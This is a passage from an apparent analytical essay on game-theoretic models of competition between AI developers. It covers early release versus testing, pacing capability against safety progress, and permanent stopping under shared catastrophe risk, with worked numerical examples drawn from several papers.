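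If B releases early, A does better to wait, getting 18 rather than 17.5, but if B waits, A does better to release early, getting 17 rather than 8.5. In equilibrium, one developer releases early and the other waits and learns from that release. Each would prefer to be the one that waits.

The table varies the chance that the systems are unsafe, the accuracy of the test, and the head start, which is the market share a developer keeps if it alone releases early.

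| Chance unsafe | Test catches | Head start | Both early, each earns | Only one early, it earns | Its rival earns | Neither early, each earns | Who releases early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 70% | 60% | 17.5 | 17.0 | 18.0 | 8.5 | One |
| 55% | 95% | 60% | 17.5 | 17.0 | 18.0 | 19.8 | Neither |
| 55% | 95% | 65% | 17.5 | 19.3 | 15.8 | 19.8 | Both or neither |
| 55% | 95% | 75% | 17.5 | 23.8 | 11.3 | 19.8 | Both |
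| 60% | 70% | 60% | 10.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 4.7 | Neither |

With a head start of 75 percent, both developers release early and earn 17.5, although they would earn 19.8 if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. The last row shows the opposite problem. Both would earn 10 by releasing early, but each would rather let the other take the risk, so neither releases early and each earns 4.7.

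This second outcome is a failure only for the developers. Choi and colleagues show that society does best when neither developer releases early, if the harm to society is far greater than the developers' liability and the two periods matter equally.

In the first row, two developers who take turns revising their plans soon settle into an outcome where one releases early and the other waits. If they revise simultaneously, they can keep switching between both releasing early and both waiting. In another equilibrium, each chooses at random and releases early 94 percent of the time. The hope that a rival will experiment first therefore does little to discourage early release when testing is poor and developers do poorly if both wait.

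### Releasing early because the rival will

The third row of the table has two equilibria, one in which both developers release early and one in which both wait. If A expects B to release early, A earns 17.5 by releasing early and 15.8 by waiting. If A expects B to wait, A earns 19.3 by releasing early and 19.8 by waiting. Choi and colleagues call the first equilibrium a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out. As in a stag hunt, both developers prefer the equilibrium in which they wait, but A will wait only if it is at least about 75 percent sure that B will too.

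The reason is easiest to see with a perfect test, because the developer can then learn by waiting anything an early release would reveal. The only gain from releasing early is then the head start, which equals the chance that both systems are safe multiplied by the extra market share. This gain is the same whether A is getting ahead of B or keeping B from getting ahead, but the first-period loss is 10 for a developer that releases alone and only 5 for one that shares the market. Neither releases early if the gain is below 5, and both do if it is above 10. Between 5 and 10, each releases early only if it expects the other to.

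This result depends on liability halving when the developers share the market, which may be reasonable for ordinary product failures but is doubtful for a catastrophe. If an unsafe system instead costs its developer the full 100 however many customers the developer has, each developer expects to lose 32.5 in the first period when both release early. A rival's early release now discourages a developer from releasing early too, so the fear of missing out disappears. With a perfect test and a head start of 75 percent, exactly one developer releases early.

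### What moves the boundaries

A larger head start makes early release more attractive to each developer, whatever the rival does. It does not change the developers' combined earnings, because one's extra share comes out of the other's. A larger head start can therefore lead both to release early when both would be better off waiting, as happens between the second and fourth rows of the table.

Correlation between the two systems' risks increases the gain from going first, because a head start is valuable only if both systems turn out to be safe, and that is more likely when their risks are correlated. With a perfect test, a 55 percent chance that each system is unsafe and a head start of 75 percent, the gain rises from 5.1 with no correlation to 11.3 with perfect correlation. At a correlation of about 0.8, the gain passes 10, and both developers release early whatever each expects the other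 to do.

But correlation also lets each developer learn more from the other's release. When the rival releases early, the effect of higher correlation depends on whether a developer whose own system has passed its test would still release after seeing the rival's system fail. If so, it has little to learn by letting the rival go first, and higher correlation strengthens its reason to match the early release. Otherwise, higher correlation strengthens its reason to wait and see what happens to the rival's system. When the rival is also waiting, there is no release to learn from, and higher correlation always favours going first.

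In this model, better tests never make early release more attractive, but they can turn a sensible early release into a race to the bottom. With a head start of 75 percent and perfect correlation, both developers release early even if the test catches only 70 percent of unsafe systems. Releasing early is also the best outcome for them at that level, because waiting together would earn each only 8.5. Once the test catches more than about 90 percent, they would do better to wait together, but they still release early.

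This matters only over a limited range of risks. When liability equals profit and the two periods count equally, both developers release early if the chance that a system is unsafe is below 50 percent. Above about 73 percent, neither releases early, whatever the head start or the correlation, provided the test is good enough that a system that passes it is worth releasing later. As risk rises between these limits, the typical problem changes from too much early release to too little.

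### When the harm falls on everyone

In Choi and colleagues' model, liability falls on the developer that releases an unsafe system. A developer can always avoid liability by waiting, so greater liability encourages restraint. Two models of shared disasters give opposite results on whether fear of the disaster also encourages restraint.

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats releasing AGI as an option, a right to pay a fixed cost and collect a prize whose value fluctuates. Uncertainty usually favours waiting in such problems because a firm that waits can choose to invest only when conditions are good, as Steg explains in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015). *Quick or Persistent?* (2015) also finds that investment comes later on average when the future is uncertain. In *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, if demand is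 volatile enough, two rivals adopt together at the date that is best for society.

Tan finds no such restraint. Suppose releasing AGI costs 10 and the first side to release it takes the whole prize, worth 20. The release is safe with 80 percent probability, and each side loses 100 in a disaster. The first to release expects 16 from the prize, minus 20 for the risk of disaster and 10 for the cost of release, a total of −14. The other side expects −20, because it bears the same risk and wins nothing. Releasing first is therefore better than being beaten, even though its expected payoff is negative.

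A developer does better by releasing first than by letting its rival do so whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, but releasing first is profitable only when the prize is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If a disaster causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the upper limit rises to 262.5, but the lower limit stays at 12.5 because the harm is shared and cancels out when the two options are compared.

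Volatility does not appear in either limit because both compare payoffs at the moment of release. Tan omits the value of the option to wait, deferring it to later work. Uncertainty would restrain a race through that value, so the model gives no evidence that uncertainty fails to do so.

It also leaves out the possibility that both sides wait. With the prize at 20, neither side loses anything as long as both wait, so each would wait if it were sure the other would. But that confidence is easily lost. If both expect a race once the prize reaches 37.5, each prefers to release just before the other, when the danger is almost the same. The trigger then moves down towards 12.5, just as the release date moved earlier in the first example. Tan's conclusion holds if both sides are convinced a race is coming.

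Overconfidence makes matters worse. If each side believes its own AGI would be safe with 80 percent probability and its rival's with only 75 percent, the lower limit falls from 12.5 to 6.25. It falls further if the potential disaster is worse, because each side is then more anxious to stop the other from releasing.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, also assume that a disaster harms both sides, but in their model this shared harm can deter early release. Two states gradually learn about a technology until one of them can deploy it without risk. In each period, each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The payoff is 0 for winning, −*e* for losing and −1 for both sides in a disaster. The parameter *e* measures the enmity between the states and lies between 0 and 1, because losing is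 worse than winning but better than a disaster.

If two equally advanced states both wait until the technology is safe, each wins half the time and expects −*e*/2. Suppose that an early attempt would end the race with probability *s*, by victory or by disaster, and that the probability of disaster is *d*. The attempt improves a state's prospects by *se*/2 but costs it *d*. Waiting is therefore an equilibrium if

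d ≥ se/2

for every version that the states could deploy. If losing is half as bad as a disaster and an attempt has a 20 percent chance of ending the race, a 5 percent risk of disaster is enough to deter it.

The two models differ because they compare release with different alternatives. In Tan's model, if one side does not release now, its rival makes an equally dangerous release. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state that waits can expect the technology to become safe if its rival also waits. This condition matters because Stafford and colleagues focus on the equilibrium with the lowest risk of disaster. In a middle range of their calculations, states refrain from the riskiest deployments only if they expect each other to refrain.

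A state that has fallen behind is harder to deter from deploying early, because it will probably lose if it waits. If enmity is high and its less advanced technology works reasonably well, it takes the risk, and the danger falls if it catches up. If enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, it waits until it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

Making the technology safer can also raise the overall chance of a disaster. In one of the paper's examples, losing is 30 percent as bad as a disaster and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version each state can build has a risk of disaster above about 20 percent per attempt, neither deploys anything while the gap lasts. If safety research lowers that risk below about 17 percent, both deploy their most powerful version at every stage, and a disaster becomes more likely overall.

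### If a release cannot be withdrawn

Choi and colleagues assume that an unsafe system becomes evident within one period and that its developer can then withdraw it without further harm. If the harm instead continued through the second period, a developer whose system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe would expect early release to lose money in both periods, whatever its rival did. Waiting never loses money, because a developer can always decide not to release. Neither developer would then release early, however large the head start, so the possibility of withdrawal is what makes early release worth trying.

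The outcome can change even if only a fairly small share of the harm continues after withdrawal. In the fourth row of the table, both developers release early. If more than about 7 percent of the harm continues, waiting together also becomes an equilibrium. Above about 23 percent, it is the only equilibrium.

At lower risks, developers may still release early even when they cannot withdraw their systems. In one case, correlation is perfect, each system has a 40 percent chance of being unsafe, and a test catches 70 percent of unsafe systems. Two developers who can withdraw their systems both release early under these conditions. If they cannot withdraw them, both wait when the head start is 60 percent but release early when it is 75 percent.

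Irreversibility encourages restraint here because the developer pays for the continuing harm. Developers in Tan's model also cannot withdraw a release, since the first release ends the game, but they still race. In that model, holding back does not protect a developer that expects its rival to release anyway.

Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight AI, models whose trained parameters anyone can download, to reduce the advantage of going first. But a developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. If the developer is liable for harm those copies cause, it has an extra reason to test before release. Without that liability, the policy still reduces the advantage of going first, but it also removes the safeguard of being able to withdraw the model.

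## Adjusting the speed of development under a shared risk of disaster

A release is a single event, but competing developers can speed up or slow down their research at any time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms with this freedom will keep to a safe pace without government intervention. The heads of several AI companies called for such pacing in September 2026, but an explicit agreement could break antitrust law, so it matters whether firms can pace themselves without one. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such an agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

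### Speed, safety and profit

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. Safety is the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle. It advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it can happen only while the frontier is above safety. During that time, its hazard rate (the probability per unit of time, given that none has happened yet) is λ. A firm that pauses above safety therefore remains in danger until safety catches up with the frontier.

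If A's capability is *x* and B's is *y*, A earns profit at the rate

e^(αx − βy).

A's progress raises A's profit at rate α, and B's progress lowers it at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. Development itself costs nothing, and the firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and λ is constant at 0.9, all per period. If a period is ten years, the discount rate is 30 percent a year and the hazard is 9 percent a year. A profit stream that starts at 1 and whose expected present value shrinks at rate *k* is worth 1/*k* in total. If both firms start at the safety threshold and race, profits grow at 1 while discounting and the hazard subtract 3.9, so racing is worth 1/2.9, or 0.345. If both pace, moving at speed *g*, profits grow at 0.5 and there is no hazard, so pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.400. With ten-year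 periods, racing is worth about 3.4 years of current profit and pacing is worth 4 years.

Suppose first that the two firms had to fix their speeds forever.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| **A races** | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

In a one-time choice, these payoffs would create a prisoner's dilemma, and both firms would race. But the firms in the model can respond to each other immediately. If A starts racing and B follows at once, A gets 0.345 instead of 0.417, which is less than the 0.400 it would get if both kept pacing. Pacing can therefore be an equilibrium. If B noticed only after a delay, A would collect some of the extra profit before B responded.

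### Three ranges of risk

Slowing from full speed to *g* reduces a firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)α. If its rival slows down too, the firm regains (1 − *g*)β. Slowing down is worthwhile when it reduces the hazard by more than it reduces profit growth, which gives two cutoffs.

| Hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
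| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

At the lower cutoff, racing together and pacing together are worth the same:

1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

Below it, both firms would rather race, so binding promises would not help. Pacing also cannot last, because either firm can guarantee itself the value of racing by going at full speed, whatever its rival does.

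The upper cutoff comes from a leader whose rival always races. While it is ahead, the leader controls the frontier. If it paces on the safety threshold, its profit grows at *g*α − β without risk, and if the rival never caught up, this would be worth

1/(r + β − gα),

which is 0.333 in the example. Racing is worth more than that when λ is below 1 and less when λ is above 1. At a hazard of 1.5, for example, racing is worth only 0.286, so a leader gains by pacing for a while even if it expects the race to resume.

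When the two firms are level, however, neither can hold the frontier back alone. Racing is ruled out at this hazard because a Markov-perfect equilibrium requires each firm's strategy to be its best response in every state, including those in which it leads.

If the hazard rises as the frontier moves further above safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold worth the same as under the rising hazard. The effective hazard averages the hazards met during a race, with more weight on the early ones because later profits are discounted and may never arrive. An effective hazard of 0.9 could come from a hazard that starts at zero and rises by about 6.4 for each unit of distance above safety.

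A much simpler game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three ranges. Each developer is either always safe or always unsafe, and an unsafe developer may lose everything. If the probability of that loss is below 51.5 percent, unsafe development is the only equilibrium. Between 51.5 and 92.1 percent, safe and unsafe development are both equilibria, and above 92.1 percent, safe development is the only one.

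### Why one firm cannot end the race

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms prefer pacing to racing, but if they are racing, neither gains by slowing down alone. When they are level and one slows down, its rival still pushes the frontier forward just as fast. The slower firm faces the same danger and earns 0.256 instead of 0.345.

A leader can lower the risk, but only until its rival catches up. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the leader is exactly at the safety threshold and 0.1 units ahead, which is a year of full-speed work if a period is ten years. If the leader paces, a racing rival catches up after two years, and then the race resumes. The two safe years do not make up for the lost lead, because this plan is worth 0.3396 relative to the leader's current profit, while racing immediately is worth 0.3448. If the rival would start pacing once it caught up, the same slowdown would be worth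 0.370. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

In other models, one firm's restraint does slow its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found this for firms that divide a budget between speed and safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found the same for three laboratories that each choose a constant share of their computing for capability research. When all three race, each uses 50 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one cuts its share to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs to 35 percent, and the chance falls to 57 percent. A rule binding all three to the same low share would reduce the chance to 6 percent.

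Rivals in Gan's model can react this way because they are at an intermediate speed, where a small change in incentives changes their choice. Fudenberg and Koh's racing firms are at the maximum speed and strictly prefer it, so they stay there when a rival slows down.

### What the pacing strategy requires

In the pacing equilibrium, each firm's speed depends on whether it is ahead, behind or level, and on how far the frontier is from the safety threshold. Firms that are level race until they reach the threshold, and then both move at speed *g*. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up.

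A firm that is behind always races. This adds no danger while the leader stays where it is, because the follower is working below the frontier. It also makes the leader more willing to wait, since the follower will catch up sooner and both can then pace together. The leader anticipates this, so if its lead is small, it stays at the safety threshold until the follower catches up. If its lead is large and the hazard is in the middle range, it keeps racing, because waiting would mean giving up years of higher profit.

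Overshooting safety creates a similar limit. Suppose level firms are a distance *D* above safety. Pausing until safety catches up takes *D*/*g*, during which profits do not grow and the hazard continues. At a hazard of 0.9, pausing and then pacing is worth

(1 − w)/3.9 + 0.4w, where w = e^(−3.9D/g).

This exceeds the 0.345 from racing only if *D* is below about 0.062. At that value, the pause would last about 15 months. Above it, both firms would rather keep racing, so the pacing strategy is to race. Even two firms that could make a binding agreement to wait would prefer to race forever, so distrust is not what causes the pause to fail.

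The table gives both limits at different hazards, assuming a period lasts ten years. The lead is measured in months of full-speed work by a leader at the safety threshold.

| Hazard | Racing is worth | Largest lead a leader gives up | Longest pause after an overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | None | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 5 months | 4 months |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 35 months | 15 months |
| 1.5 | 0.286 | Any | 27 months |

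As the hazard rises, firms are at first willing to wait longer, but never more than about 41 months in this example. When the hazard is very high, waiting offers little protection because a disaster will probably happen before safety catches up.

With a constant hazard, going further above safety adds no danger, which makes continuing to race more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a limit also exists when the hazard rises with distance, as long as it doesn't rise at an increasing rate. A rising hazard can also lead a firm that is ahead and already above safety to race a little further before it pauses, because the longer lead brings higher profits while its rival catches up.

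The pacing equilibrium can recover from small mistakes. Suppose both firms are pacing at a hazard of 0.9 and A speeds up by accident for six months. B is slightly behind, so it races too and stays close. When A notices the mistake, both pause for about six months until safety catches up, and then pacing resumes. Development is ahead of safety for that year, which carries a disaster risk of about 9 percent. If the accident had lasted longer than 15 months, neither firm would have gone back to pacing.

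Racing firms that hope to switch to pacing face the same deadline. They must switch together within 15 months of passing the safety threshold. After that, even a coordinated switch would leave both worse off by their own reckoning.

### What favours pacing

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms give up less growth when they slow down to match it. At a hazard of 0.9, racing is the only equilibrium if *g* is below 0.1, racing and pacing are both equilibria if *g* is between 0.1 and 0.55, and pacing is the only equilibrium if *g* is above 0.55.

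Even very fast safety progress does not always end racing. When the hazard rises with distance, a *g* close to 1 makes racing less dangerous as well as less profitable relative to pacing, because racing firms pull away from safety slowly. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, racing remains an equilibrium for every *g* below 1 if the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit of distance, and pacing is never an equilibrium if it rises by less than 2.

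A higher hazard also favours pacing, so a less dangerous technology can lead to more disasters. At a hazard of 0.4, the firms race and have a 33 percent chance of disaster within ten years. At 1.5, two level firms that pace from the safety threshold face no risk of disaster.

Patience discourages racing only if the hazard rises during a race. If the hazard is constant, neither cutoff depends on the discount rate *r*. With the rising hazard described earlier, lowering *r* from 3 to 2 makes the firms give more weight to the dangerous later years, which raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.12. This is above the upper cutoff, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

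Stronger rivalry (a larger β) also makes pacing easier to sustain. If β rises from 1 to 1.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The firms then mostly take profits from each other, so they lose little when both slow down.

### The threat of renewed racing

Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies that depend on the whole history of play. One, which game theorists call a grim trigger, is the promise described earlier to pace until someone breaks the plan and then race forever. The threat is credible when the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, because racing is then the best response to a rival that races.

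This threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each firm values pacing at least as much as racing at every point along the path. With the profit formula above, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as before, so punishing past behaviour does not extend the range of risks at which pacing is possible when firms see each other's speed immediately. Such punishment also removes the chance to recover from small mistakes, which the original pacing strategy allows.

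At low risk, no threat can sustain permanent pacing from the safety threshold. Each firm can guarantee itself the value of racing, so any subgame-perfect equilibrium must pay the two firms at least twice that amount in total. If the firms are also impatient enough, no other course of events pays them that much, so both race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. The proof requires

r + λ > (α² + β²)/(α − β),

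where λ is the effective hazard. The right-hand side is 5 in the example, so a discount rate of 3 is too low. With a discount rate of 5, perpetual racing would be the only outcome at any hazard below 0.5.

More patient firms may gain by taking turns in the lead, because a firm that is far ahead earns a great deal. When the hazard is constant and in the middle range, and *r* + λ is below α, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which one firm races while the other waits, then they swap. Both firms earn more than they would from pacing, but they spend time above safety to do so. Cooperation that benefits the firms can therefore be more dangerous than pacing.

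Fear of disaster still limits how much risk the firms can run. A firm that pauses can count on its rival to protect the rival's own future profits, which guarantees the pausing firm a minimum payoff. A path with too much risk could not give both firms that minimum. Fudenberg and Koh use this argument to put an upper bound on the probability of disaster in every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts with the firms level at the safety threshold, if *r* > α and *g* > 1/2.

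Studies of repeated games often rely on a folk theorem, under which sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation. *Catastrophe and Cooperation* (Heijnen and Dam, 2018) shows that patience does not guarantee this in a model where countries face a climate catastrophe that would permanently change the game.

### Unequal firms and costly development

Fudenberg and Koh's main results assume identical firms, but their condition for the grim trigger also covers firms with different profits. Both firms must prefer pacing to racing, so whether pacing holds depends on the firm with more to gain from growth. Suppose B's profit rises with its own capability at a rate of 3 instead of 2. At a hazard of 0.9, racing is worth 0.526 to B and pacing is worth 0.5, so B would race even though A would be willing to pace.

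Differences between firms can also break the racing equilibrium. If A's profit rises at rate 1.6 with its own capability, A prefers to pace whenever it has a lead and the hazard is above 0.8, even against a rival that always races. Such differences therefore tend to narrow the range in which each equilibrium holds. If A's rate is 1.6 and B's is 3, neither pacing permanently nor racing in every state is an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9.

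Pacing becomes more attractive if racing costs more. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader whose rival is racing does only slightly better by racing than by pacing. If racing cost a firm an extra 4 percent of its profit, the leader would slow down and racing would no longer be an equilibrium. At a hazard of 0.3, where only racing is an equilibrium when development is free, an extra cost of about 8 percent of profit would make pacing an equilibrium. These small percentages suggest that leaving costs out of the model affects its results a good deal. But a company that has already paid for its chips saves little by slowing down, so its decision is closer to the one in the model.

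### Uncertain hazards

The firms in the model know the hazard and agree on it, but real estimates differ widely. For a period of rapid AI progress at full speed, Gan uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe as a high case and 25 percent as a low one, and notes that surveys asking AI researchers broader questions report medians of 5 to 10 percent. The cumulative hazard over that period is nearly five times as large in Gan's high case as in the low one, while the upper cutoff in the worked example is only twice the lower one. Two well-informed firms could therefore disagree about whether pacing is worthwhile at all, and the more optimistic one could end it.

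Uncertainty about the hazard favours racing even if both firms hold the same beliefs. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the hazard is 9 and a 90 percent chance that there is no hazard. The average is still 0.9, but racing is now worth 0.459, more than the 0.400 from pacing, and the effective hazard is only 0.18. A hazard of 2 destroys half the value of racing and a hazard of 9 destroys nearly all of it, so the extreme case adds much less to the expected loss than to the average hazard. Firms that suspect a small chance of extreme danger may therefore race when a known hazard equal to the average would support pacing.

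### Safety progress that depends on the firms

The assumption that safety advances at a fixed speed is harder to judge. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats safety research, capability research and serving customers as competing for the same computing power. If a firm that slows down moves computing power to safety research, safety advances faster, which favours pacing. In the worked example, a leader whose slowdown raised *g* from 0.5 to above 0.55 would do better to pace, even against a rival that always raced.

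Other links between capability and safety push towards racing. Gan reports Amodei's argument that safety researchers now achieve much more than they could a few years ago because they have better models. If so, holding back the frontier also holds back safety, and pacing offers less growth. One firm's safety research also benefits its rival, so both may do too little of it and leave *g* low. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

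More productive safety research can also encourage firms to speed up. In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories kept the same research share. Instead, they raise that share from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance falls only to 66 percent. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours restraint because firms in their model can avoid all risk by staying at the safety threshold, and a higher *g* lets them grow faster there. Gan's laboratories have no risk-free speed, so they have less reason to hold back when safety research removes some of the danger.

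## Stopping development for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can never restart development once they stop, unlike firms that can adjust their speed and so pause and resume. Two identical firms, A and B, develop at the same fixed speed until they stop, so a firm's technology level equals the time it has spent developing. After stopping, a firm keeps earning from the technology it has built, though a rival that continues takes some of its customers. A disaster can end both firms' profits forever, but only while at least one of them is still developing.

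In the basic version, each firm sees immediately when the other stops and knows that the other is rational. If a firm is slow to detect a stop or has doubts about its rival, the outcome can be much more dangerous.

### The ceiling and the floor

Suppose the firms are level and B has just stopped. If A also stops, it earns its current profit forever. If it continues a little longer, its future profits grow, but a disaster may wipe them out. The profit A earns in the meantime exactly makes up for having to wait for the rest, so the discount rate doesn't affect A's choice. A should continue as long as its proportional profit growth is greater than the hazard rate.

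The ceiling is the level at which the hazard rises to match that growth. The floor comes from the same comparison for a firm whose rival has made no progress. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm a monopolist.

In one of their examples, a firm with technology *x* and a lead of *d* over its rival earns profit in proportion to

e^(βx) / (1 + e^(−γd)).

The top line is the value of the firm's own technology, which grows at rate β. The rest is its market share, and γ measures how sharply customers favour the better product. Developing further raises profit at the rate β + γ(1 − *s*), where *s* is the firm's current share. Let β be 0.3 and γ be 1, and let the hazard start at 0.2 per period and grow at a rate of 0.4.

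For level firms, *s* is one half and profit grows at 0.8. The ceiling is therefore where

0.2e^(0.4t) = 0.8,

which gives *t* = 2.5 ln 4, or about 3.5 periods. For the floor, the rival is stuck at zero, so the condition is

0.3 + 1/(e^t + 1) = 0.2e^(0.4t),

and *t* is about 1.9.

Doubling both firms' profits would not move either threshold, because a disaster would also destroy twice as much. A larger market can make firms stop sooner. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms compete by choosing how much to produce (Cournot competition), and better technology lowers their costs. If demand is high, they already earn wide margins, so a further cost cut raises their profits by a smaller proportion, while a disaster could still wipe out all of those profits.

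### Why neither firm passes the ceiling

The proof works backwards from the last firm still developing. Suppose A has already stopped and B reaches the ceiling alone. B is level with A or ahead of it, so B's profit grows at a rate of at most 0.8. The hazard is already 0.8 and rising, so B stops.

Suppose both firms reach the ceiling. If A stops, B will see this and stop too, for the reason just given, and A will have half of a safe market. If A continues, the best outcome for it is that B stays where it is, and even then the extra profit would not justify the risk. A therefore stops, and so does B.

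A threat by B to keep racing whatever A did would not be credible. Unlike players in a simultaneous stag hunt, each firm here can see when its rival has stopped, and the two don't need an agreement.

The floor holds because the last active firm always has at least as much to gain from continuing as the monopolist does. The firms also cannot stop together below the ceiling, because each would rather pull ahead after the other stops.

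### How dangerous the ceiling is

In this example, there is a 78 percent chance of disaster before the firms reach the ceiling on development. Both would do better to stop at about 1.0, where the hazard equals the 0.3 growth rate that remains when neither gains on the other. The chance of disaster by that point is 22 percent. With a discount rate of 0.1 and the market's initial profit set at 1 per period, each firm would expect a discounted profit of 5.3 from stopping there, compared with 3.6 from continuing to the ceiling.

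The firms can't stop at 1.0 without a binding agreement. If A stopped there, B would continue to 2.3 and expect about 7.1, leaving A with 1.9. Between 1.0 and the ceiling, the firms face something like a prisoner's dilemma. Stopping becomes a coordination problem only at the ceiling.

Stronger rivalry pushes the ceiling up. The table varies γ and leaves the other numbers unchanged.

| Rivalry, γ | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster before the ceiling |
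|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 58% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 94% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 98% |

With no rivalry, the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, and the floor and ceiling coincide. As γ increases, the ceiling keeps rising, but the floor soon starts to fall. When customers care a lot about quality, a firm far ahead of its rival already has nearly all of them, so it gains little by going further.

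A more dangerous technology lowers both thresholds, sometimes by enough to make a disaster less likely overall. If the initial hazard were 0.4 instead of 0.2 and γ were 1, the ceiling would fall to 1.7, and the chance of a disaster before that point would fall to 63 percent.

### Stopping together or one after the other

Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium, either both firms stop at the ceiling, or one stops first and the other follows later, both below the ceiling.

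The follower's reaction curve shows when the second firm will stop, given when the first did. For γ = 1, it passes through these points:

| First firm stops at | Second firm stops at | First firm expects | Second firm expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The curve starts at the floor and slopes upward, with a slope between 0.4 and 0.5, so the stopping dates are strategic complements. At the ceiling, the second firm's best response is to stop immediately.

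A firm that waits until the ceiling expects at least 3.6, whether its rival stops first or both stop together. A firm that stops first before then expects less, so with these numbers both firms stop at the ceiling in every equilibrium.

That changes when rivalry is strong. At γ = 3, the ceiling is 5.5, and each firm's expected payoff would be only 1.9 if both went that far. If A instead stops at about 3.9, B stops at about 4.2, and their expected payoffs rise to 2.1 for A and 3.4 for B. A gets only about a quarter of the market, but it avoids the stretch from 4.2 to 5.5, where the chance of disaster is more than 80 percent.

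The reaction curve is also steeper here, with a slope of about 0.8 near these dates. If A stops earlier, B stops earlier by almost as much, so the gap between them stays small. In Fudenberg and Koh's calculations with these values of β and the hazard, the outcome changes from stopping together to stopping at different times at a γ of about 1.8.

Each firm would like the other to go first, because the firm that goes second does better. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium that assigns the roles in advance, so one firm chooses its preferred date and the other waits for it. They don't explain how two real competitors would settle who goes first.

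Neither pattern is stable. If A stops at 3 by mistake when γ is 1, B continues to 3.3 and A's market share is permanently 44 percent. Stopping too late does less lasting damage to the balance between them. If both overshoot the ceiling, they stop as soon as they realise it, but by then they have run an extra risk of disaster.

### When stopping does not end the danger

The assumption that danger ends with development matters a great deal. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that stays forever at the level it had reached when the last firm stopped. Stopping then only prevents the hazard from rising further, and the ceiling is where profit growth for level firms falls to

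λ′/(r + λ),

where λ is the hazard, λ′ is the rate at which it is rising and *r* is the discount rate. In the main example, with γ = 1, this expression is always below 0.4, while profit growth for level firms is 0.8. The ceiling disappears, and the theorem no longer limits how far the firms go.

Lasting danger can also give firms more reason to stop early, when each step adds a large permanent risk. If the hazard grew at a rate of 1 instead of 0.4, the ceiling would be 1.4 with danger that ends and 0.7 with danger that lasts. For AI, whether the danger lasts may depend on its source. The danger from a risky training run ends when the developer halts it, but a capable model that thieves have copied remains dangerous after development stops.

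In another variant, the hazard depends on how many firms are still developing. The hazard from a single firm then sets the ceiling, because the proof depends on what the last firm still developing would do. The extra danger from a second firm does not lower the ceiling, but it makes reaching it riskier.

### Can an AI laboratory stop for good?

Fudenberg and Koh defend treating a stop as permanent by arguing that rebuilding teams, infrastructure and organisational capacity could cost too much for a firm to return within the period that matters. That seems plausible for a small developer that sells its chips and loses its researchers, but less so for the leading laboratories.

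In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that the company resumed some paused work after case-by-case assessment, and that tighter security caused significant costs and delays. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported a temporary pause at another leading laboratory. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models after a security incident in September, and *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reported in late October that this training had restarted. Restarting was expensive but took only weeks.

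Proposals for longer pauses also tend to include a restart. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and resume in 2040.

### Going first when a pause can be lifted
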